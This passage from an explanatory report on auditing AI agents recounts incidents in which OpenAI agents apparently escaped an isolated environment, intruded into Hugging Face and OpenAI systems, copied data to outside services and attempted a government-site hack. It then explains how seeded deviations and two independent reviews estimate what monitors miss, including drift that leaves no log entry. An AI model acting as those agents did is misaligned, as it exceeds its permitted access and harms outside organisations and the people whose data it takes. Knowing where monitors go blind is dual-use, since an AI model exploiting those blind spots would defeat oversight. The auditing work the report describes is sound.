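An audit can stop harm that is still under way, but it can't unsend an email or take back data that an outsider has copied. The agents' main intrusion into Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but they went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. If OpenAI had linked its agents to the intrusion on 14 July, it could have prevented several days of those attacks. An audit can also stop further harm from a permission that the agent still holds or a password that it has posted where other agents can read it. During its investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace credentials that the agents had found.

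The people affected can also protect themselves once they know. OpenAI's review led it to notify organisations that could then repair weaknesses on their own sites. After the Medicare case, the Australian government told its departments to take stock of their ageing technology. In the invoice example, a list of the eleven customers who received reminders would let the officer apologise to them before they complain. These benefits shrink with every week of delay, so the 30 days between finding the Services Australia case and reporting it matter.

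A good trace can limit how much damage people have to assume. If the log lists every file the agent opened, the data's owner can warn the people whose data was in those files and reassure everyone else. If the log records only that the agent signed in, the owner has to assume the agent read everything its account could reach. OpenAI is also trying to remove the transferred images from the services that received them, which it first had to identify.

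One confirmed case can lead to others. After finding an agent that copied data to an outside service, the auditor should search every run for contact with that service and for similar behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI found the Services Australia case through this kind of follow-up work, not through a complaint from the agency.

### Measuring misses with seeded deviations

An auditor can't count missed drift directly, but can estimate it with seeded deviations. Someone other than the reviewers should plant these by altering copies of old runs or staging new ones in a test system, then keep a private list of the changes and mix these runs with ordinary ones. The usual software and reviewers then check all the runs, without the reviewers knowing which are tests.

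The seeded deviations should cover every kind of drift that the audit claims to catch. For drift across many runs, the tester can start the same harmless job several times under one approval. To test for missing logs, they can change a few rows in a test database by a route that the gateway doesn't cover. Imaginary results for 60 seeded deviations might look like this, counting each group of related runs as one deviation:

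| Where the drift shows | Planted | Flagged by software | Confirmed by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one action | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Across one run | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Across many runs | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Nowhere in the agent's logs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 60 | 34 | 29 |

The audit caught 29 of the 60 planted deviations, or 48%. If the tester had planted only deviations that show in one action, the audit would have caught about 90%, and the company might have believed its audit was excellent. The catch rate for each kind of deviation is therefore more informative than the total. The table also shows that the software missed 26 deviations, while reviewers wrongly dismissed only five, so training the reviewers more would help little.

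Suppose the same audit finds 45 real cases of drift. A catch rate of 48% would imply about 93 cases in all, and a rate of 90% would imply 50. Both estimates assume that the seeded deviations resemble the real ones in kind and difficulty, which nobody can fully check because the real cases that the audit missed are unknown. Small samples add uncertainty. The audit missed all ten deviations in the fourth row, but its true catch rate for that kind could still be as high as about 26%.

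An audit should also be tested on cases that weren't used to tune it. OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of the same types of behaviour, so the monitor may do less well on an unfamiliar incident.

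The September incident was a fairer test because it was new. The monitoring caught it within 15 minutes but underrated the severity of some similar cases. Testers can get the same kind of evidence without waiting for an accident by planting new deviations each time and retiring old ones once the checker's developers know about them.

Testers can also use seeded deviations to measure delay by recording when the software flags each one, when a person opens it and when somebody acts. In the September incident those times were about 15 minutes, 18 minutes and two and a half hours, so faster detection software would have made hardly any difference. The test should also cover the decision itself, because on 27 June the software raised an alert and the staff investigated promptly, but they let the run continue.

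A tester can't use seeded departures to test for harm that the plan allows, because that harm involves no departure from the plan. The tester can instead give the approver a plan with a known flaw, such as deleting duplicates without checking them for customers' requests, and see whether the approver objects.

### Estimating misses with two independent reviews

Another way to estimate what an audit missed is to have two people review the same runs without seeing each other's findings. Ecologists use a version of this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

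Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 cases of drift and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 30 cases, so their catch rate seems to be two-thirds. If 40 cases are two-thirds of the total, there are 60 in all. In general:

estimated total = (first reviewer's cases × second reviewer's cases) / cases in common

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different cases out of an estimated 60, so they missed about 10. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

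The calculation assumes that one reviewer finding a case doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. In practice, some cases are harder for everyone to find. Suppose there were 40 more cases that left no entry in the log. Both reviewers worked from the log, so neither could have found them. The estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100, and the reviewers would have missed 50 cases instead of 10.

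The estimate is also too low if some cases are merely hard for both reviewers to find. For example, each reviewer might find 80% of 50 easy cases and 20% of 50 hard ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 74 |
| True total | 50 | 50 | 100 |
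| Estimated missed by both | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| Actually missed by both | 2 | 32 | 34 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group but not for the two together, because easy cases dominate the overlap and make both reviewers look better than they are. The auditor should therefore calculate a separate estimate for each kind of drift, although a small overlap makes an estimate unreliable. If both reviewers had found three of the same hard cases instead of two, the estimate for that group would have fallen from 50 to 33.

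Contact between the reviewers also makes the estimate too low. If the second reviewer had seen the first one's list, and 28 of the second reviewer's 30 cases matched it as a result, the estimated total would be 43, with only one case missed. False alarms usually make the estimate too high. If ten of the second reviewer's 30 cases were not really drift, but all 20 shared cases were, the corrected total would be 40 × 20 / 20 = 40, with nothing missed. Before doing the calculation, someone should confirm that each case is real drift and check that differently worded reports don't describe the same event.

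When all of one reviewer's findings appear on the other's list, the formula estimates that the longer list is complete. It would therefore estimate that OpenAI's coding-agent monitor missed no cases, even if both the monitor and employees missed some.

Two judge models share blind spots if they come from the same developer or receive the same incomplete trace. It is better for the second reviewer to work from different evidence. One could read the agent's traces while the other starts from the database's change log, customers' complaints or the logs of outside services. Both would still miss some things, such as data the agent read without leaving a record anywhere, but a gap in the agent's log would no longer hide a case from both.

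Outside researchers who look for traces of OpenAI's agents on the web serve as informal second reviewers. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research firm, reported a failed attempt to hack the US Department of Education's website. According to thezvi, OpenAI was still investigating that case when the New York Times published it. The formula can't simply be applied to the researchers' list and OpenAI's, because the two groups searched different records and may have learned of cases from each other. But if outsiders find a case first and OpenAI's search of the same period should have flagged it, that is direct evidence of a miss.
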